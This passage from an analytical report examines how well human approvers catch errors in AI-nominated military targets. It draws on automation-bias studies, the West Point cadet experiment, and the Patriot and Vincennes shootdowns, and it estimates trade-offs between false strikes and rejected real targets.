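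The Army may already have some of this information. Lambert, who led the data collection in 2021, told the CSIS audience that a repository held observers' data cards and instrument readings so that analysts could later study questions nobody had thought of at the time. If the logs record when a recommendation appeared, when the approver opened an image and when he clicked, the Army could calculate how long he looked at it. It could also check how old the image was, and whether he took longer over doubtful targets or hurried when a queue formed. Pickler's task force is instead aiming for software and analysts to agree up to 90 to 95 per cent of the time. That measure would be less informative, because an analyst who accepted every recommendation unread would agree with the software 100 per cent of the time.

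## Do people catch the software's mistakes?

An approver with a clear picture and plenty of time can still accept a false target, because people tend to check a machine less once they trust it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two kinds of error that automation bias causes. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a fuel lorry that the software has marked as a rocket launcher. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software gave no alert.

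An approval step gives the operator a chance to prevent an error of commission. It does much less to prevent errors of omission, because the operator judges only what the software has marked. People can also err by rejecting an automated recommendation even when it is more reliable than their own judgment, a tendency called algorithm aversion.

Accurate software can make the remaining errors harder to catch. In a 2016 research review, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin quote this finding in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), their study of military cadets.

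Suppose 12 nominations in every 1,000 are wrong. About three in ten batches of 100 will then contain no errors. Each careful check takes time and almost always confirms what the software reported, so the person approving targets has little reason to keep checking. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a medical paper, reports that people are least likely to catch errors when a system has been generally reliable, they are doing several tasks at once and their shift is ending. All three conditions could easily apply to a targeting cell in a long battle.

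Fewer false targets can get through with more accurate software, even if the approver catches a smaller share of its mistakes. If 12 nominations in 1,000 are wrong and the approver catches 10 per cent of them, about 11 false targets get through. If 200 in 1,000 are wrong and the approver catches 90 per cent, 20 get through.

### The West Point study

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025 they surveyed 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, out of 529 they had invited from a compulsory international relations course. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university.

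The civilians came from an earlier survey. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) gave the same test to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

Participants used an aircraft's wing taper, wing tips and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds. In each one they had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. They also randomly varied whether the advice was right.

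| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice of any kind | 14% | 23% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of the trials analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of the trials analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

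The last three rows cover only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. The estimated chance of following wrong advice is the better measure of bias, because the 3.9 and 9.0 per cent figures seem to include trials in which the AI was right. On either measure, cadets were less than half as likely as civilians to be misled. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the estimated chance are fairly wide, at 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for civilians.

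The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to trust. Kahn and colleagues write that they kept only trials in which the AI's advice differed from the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, about 44 per cent of them with AI advice. That would produce about 519 trials with advice before any exclusions, and the analysis includes 516. It therefore appears to include trials in which the advice matched the cadet's answer. If so, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, received matching advice and kept the same answer would count as having rejected correct advice. The 44 per cent figure for rejecting correct advice would then greatly overstate algorithm aversion.

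The same problem would make both groups look less prone to automation bias than they were, because the total would include trials in which the person was already wrong and the AI agreed with him. The AI could not have misled him in those trials.

The civilians' practice score also complicates the comparison. They scored 52 per cent on a task with two possible answers, which is barely better than guessing, and a person who cannot tell the aircraft apart has good reason to take advice. The gap between the groups persisted after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, sex, age and attitudes to AI, so skill probably does not explain all of it.

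It is less clear what does. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may have helped, but they did not test this. Horowitz and Kahn's earlier study offers some support. People with the least AI background changed their answers after AI advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a little more background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Cadets scored well above the civilians on AI background, so they might have been past the overconfident stage. However, AI background did not significantly predict bias in the West Point analysis, which tested for a straight-line relationship and could have missed a curved one. Changing an answer is also not always a mistake, since the advice was often right.

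Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was well tested as when it was still in testing, but it made little difference whether the adviser was a person or an AI. They were paying attention to evidence of reliability, and an Army approver can do the same only if someone tells him how well the software has performed in tests.

The survey can show that automation bias varies between groups and that future officers can resist it to some degree. It is weak evidence of what an officer would do in combat, because a cadet's wrong answer killed nobody and no commander was waiting for a response. Real stakes might make an officer more careful or more hurried.

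The test also differed from an Army sensor-to-shooter chain in ways that probably made errors easier to catch. The advice was wrong in half of the advice conditions, so cadets did not spend hours with an adviser that was almost always right. They made their own identification before they heard the advice, whereas the operators at Yuma received a finished recommendation. Participants also had no chance to notice something that the adviser had failed to report, so the test measured only errors of commission.

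### Time pressure and experienced experts

People probably rely more on software when they have less time, and Horowitz and Kahn treat this as settled by earlier research. Their own experiment cannot confirm it. Participants changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds had shorter time limits, hid more of the aircraft and always came last. Any of these could have caused the difference.

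*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested two other sources of pressure, interruptions and more complex tasks, in an experiment with software that warns clinicians about prescribing errors. Participants missed errors that the software had not flagged and acted on incorrect alerts. The researchers had expected both pressures to make this worse, but neither did. The experiment did not vary the time limit, so it does not show that a 20-second decision is as good as a three-minute one. It suggests that automation bias can affect even people who are not rushed.

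Medical studies also show that experts can do badly when software misleads them. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. Accuracy among the most experienced fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

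People have done better at other tasks. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted incorrect automated diagnoses of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, so they presumably rejected about three-quarters. The wide range between these studies is a reason not to apply any one catch rate to targeting. Rating a mammogram on a scale takes finer judgment than telling a launcher from an empty field, though perhaps not much finer than telling a launcher from a fuel lorry in a satellite photograph.

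### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

US Army soldiers have already failed to catch deadly errors by a weapon's software. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, later led the Army's effort to make Patriot crews more vigilant. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he traces the problem to the origins of the software.

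Patriot has an automatic mode and a semi-automatic one, in which a person must authorise each shot. The logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything it detected would have been hostile. Patriot works much lower down, among friendly aircraft, where mistakes in identification are far more likely.

Friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles in the Iraq war. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a Defense Science Board report of nine Iraqi ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days. If the Patriot missile defense system had mistaken one sortie in 1,000 for a missile, it would have produced 41 false alarms, more than four for every real attack.

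Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the crew fired in what they believed was self-defence. The system for identifying friendly aircraft had failed, and the Tornado was returning few of the signals that might have shown it was friendly. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had limited information about what else was in the air. A British inquiry found that they had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

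Testers had already found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Ding (2025) reports in *Machine Failing* that the Army had not fixed the fault or covered it in operator training. The Patriot crew therefore had no particular reason to suspect the error that killed the two men in the Tornado.

Commanders then tried to add a human check. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. About a week later, radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare for a shot, but because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. With no real missile to hit, the interceptor found the F/A-18 with its own seeker and destroyed it.

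Accounts differ on whether a person approved that shot. Hawley describes an order that set off an automatic launch by mistake. A 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report, cited by Brookings, found that an operator approved Patriot's recommendation to fire "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed a misidentified target.

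If an operator approved a false target, he made the same kind of error that an approver at Yuma could have made during Project Convergence. If Hawley is right, the safeguard failed because the officer did not know, or forgot, what his order would do in that mode. An approver could make that mistake too, if he thought a click would forward a target for review when it actually sent a fire order.

According to Hawley, the Army trusted the system naively, prepared its crews poorly and did not accept that supervising a nearly autonomous weapon is a different job from operating one by hand. He had warned about these problems in an unpublished 1992 paper. But after Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army used less experienced crews and gave them less training. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. Breaking Defense reports that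 Paul Scharre calls the result "the illusion of human judgment".

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order, because he had not stopped the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair, since the crews had done what they were taught in training and by their commanders.

Ding puts more of the blame on how the Army and its main contractor, Raytheon, developed the software. Soldiers could give little feedback until the design was almost finished and expensive to change. He doubts that even experienced operators could have reduced the risk much, because they had so little time and information with which to overrule the system. Hawley agrees that development was a serious problem. The two differ mainly in how much they expect from better training.

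### The Navy's approach and the USS Vincennes

The Navy uses Aegis, an air defence system similar to the Army's Patriot, differently. Both systems can identify radar tracks and fire automatically, or let people make these decisions. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita found that Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, while critics said its training relied on rote drills. On Aegis ships, several qualified sailors help identify each track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned them that equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might be faulty.

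The comparison is good evidence that an organisation can make automation bias more or less likely without changing much of the technology. It does not show that the Navy's approach is safer overall, because the two services faced different threats and had few fatal errors to compare. Doubting the equipment could lead sailors to fire as well as to hold fire, because the same Navy manual told them to assume that an aircraft was hostile if time was short and they had not received the correct identification signal.

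On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an Aegis ship fighting Iranian boats in the Strait of Hormuz, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew believed the plane was an Iranian fighter descending towards them. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but that the crew did not seem to recognise this. On their account, the crew disregarded correct information from a machine, which was the opposite of the Patriot operators' mistake.

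Ding makes a narrower claim, that Aegis's altitude data correctly showed a climbing aircraft. He does not report that Aegis identified it as civilian. The display had no indicator showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so sailors had to compare altitude readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper, during a battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer on the project, had argued for such an indicator in the 1970s but lost the argument.

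The crew may also have been looking at data for the wrong aircraft. Aegis may have changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and given the old number to an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier. When the crew looked up 4474, they would then have seen accurate data for the American aircraft, which was descending. If this happened, the crew believed correct data but made a wrong decision because of how it was displayed, so Vincennes is a poor example of algorithm aversion.

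### Twelve errors in 1,000 nominations

The harm from approvers' mistakes depends on how many wrong nominations they miss and how many good ones they reject. If Murray's 98.8 per cent figure applied to nominations, 12 out of 1,000 would be wrong and the other 988 would be real targets. The table compares how three imaginary approvers would handle these 1,000 nominations, with assumed rates for both kinds of mistake.

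| Approver | Errors caught | Real targets rejected | False targets approved | Real targets lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 90% | 5% | About 1 | About 49 |
| Moderate | 50% | 1% | 6 | About 10 |
| Hurried | 10% | 0.1% | About 11 | About 1 |

The suspicious approver prevents almost ten more false strikes than the hurried one but loses about 48 more real targets, or about five for each false strike prevented. Most of his rejections are mistakes because real targets are much more common than false ones.

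Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on what the targets are. If a false target is a bus, few commanders would hesitate to let five empty supply lorries go to spare it. If it is a rock in an open desert and the real targets are launchers about to fire on a brigade, the suspicious approver could get many people killed. Too much caution could also have been dangerous in the Patriot case. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because there is often no time to ask permission to stop a ballistic missile. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

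A rejection does not have to be final, however. An approver who can send a drone for a second look may later approve most of the real targets he first rejected. This is another reason time matters, since rejecting a real target at first does much less harm when the target is going to stay where it is.

The numbers also depend on how accurate the software is. If only 44 per cent of nominations were correct, as the XVIII Airborne Corps may have found for software alone in 2021, 560 of the 1,000 would be wrong. Even the suspicious approver would approve 56 of them. None of these figures includes the targets or civilians that the software missed.

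### What the Army has not published

The most useful figure would be the share of the software's mistaken target nominations that Army approvers catch. Accounts of Yuma, Scarlet Dragon and the Ivy Sting exercises describe approvals but don't give that share or the number of rejections.

The corps's 2021 test comes closest to answering this question. If its figures measure the share of detections that were correct, 44 of every 100 detections by the software were real and 56 were false. By a rough estimate, analysts would have had to reject about 54 of the 56 false detections, or about 96 per cent, to raise the share of correct detections to 95 per cent while keeping all the real ones. This is far better than the radiologists managed. But those analysts faced software that was wrong more often than it was right, had about an hour and knew that checking was their job. Their result is weak evidence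 of how well an officer would catch mistakes when approving strikes nominated by software that is nearly always right.

Better data on FIRESTORM's recommendations would not fill this gap by itself. According to AFCEA, FIRESTORM's manager had no such data yet in 2021 but planned simulations that would record which weapons the software selected and score how well those choices used the available weapons. Such a score could show whether a cannon was the best weapon for a target, but not whether the target was real or whether a person would have noticed if it was not.

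Ordinary exercise records would not be enough either, because good software makes too few mistakes for the Army to measure how often approvers catch them. If an approver caught six of the 12 errors in 1,000 nominations, his true catch rate could be anywhere from about 21 to 79 per cent. If the Army planted 100 false nominations and he caught 50, the range would narrow to about 40 to 60 per cent. Planting errors would also let the Army test the effect of speed, by giving approvers five seconds for some nominations and a minute for others. The Army would have to mix the false nominations with many correct ones, or the approvers would become unusually suspicious.

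To interpret a rejection rate, the Army would also need to know what each rejected object really was. This is easy on a range where the Army placed the targets itself.

### Training, screens and second reviewers

The Army changed Patriot training after 2003. Crews now practise on incidents like the shootdowns and learn how to question the system's identifications. This is sensible, because operators are more likely to recognise a failure they have seen before. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that the Army had not substantially lengthened the training, and he was no longer sure what training would be adequate for supervising such a system. Years of experience also reduced the radiologists' errors without eliminating them, which is another reason for caution.

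The Army also changed when people have to make the decision. Its air defence manual now requires manual mode against aircraft and cruise missiles, where the risk to friendly aircraft is greatest. Crews typically still use automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which are the fastest threats.

Screen design can help by making the approver do some of the judging. The software could show him an unlabelled image and ask what it is before revealing its own answer. Participants in the West Point study worked in roughly this order, but nobody compared it with showing the label first, so the study does not show how much this order helps. Asking first would also add seconds, and the fastest engagements at Yuma had almost none to spare.

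Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2025 review which found that the most effective designs encourage people to question the software's output and verify it independently. The prescribing study, however, concludes that the remedies tested so far, including those aimed at verification, have had little success. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, found that how thoroughly people verified recommendations affected the quality of their decisions. The review and the prescribing study are compatible, because verification seems to work when people do it, but it is hard to get them to keep doing it.

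Adding warnings and explanations does not always help. The 2025 review found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. Too many alerts can also hide the important one, as happened on Air France Flight 447 in 2009, when the crew did not recognise a stall despite repeated warnings. A few well-chosen items may help more. On the Vincennes, an arrow showing that the airliner was climbing, or a notice that its track number had changed, might have been enough for the crew to catch the mistake.

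In theory, adding a second reviewer offers the clearest gain. If two people each catch half of the 12 errors and work independently, three false targets get through instead of six. But if either can veto a strike and each wrongly rejects 5 per cent of real targets, the number of real targets lost rises from about 49 to about 96. The gain also shrinks if both people look at the same poor image, or if the second assumes that the first has checked it. Several people on the Vincennes made the same mistake when they reported that the airliner was descending.

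The Army could limit the extra work by using second reviewers only where a mistake would do the most harm, such as near houses or friendly troops. It could also send them the software's low-confidence detections, but that would leave out errors made with high confidence. Second reviewers would also need to check a random sample of high-confidence detections, without being told which those were, to catch some of these errors and estimate how common they are.
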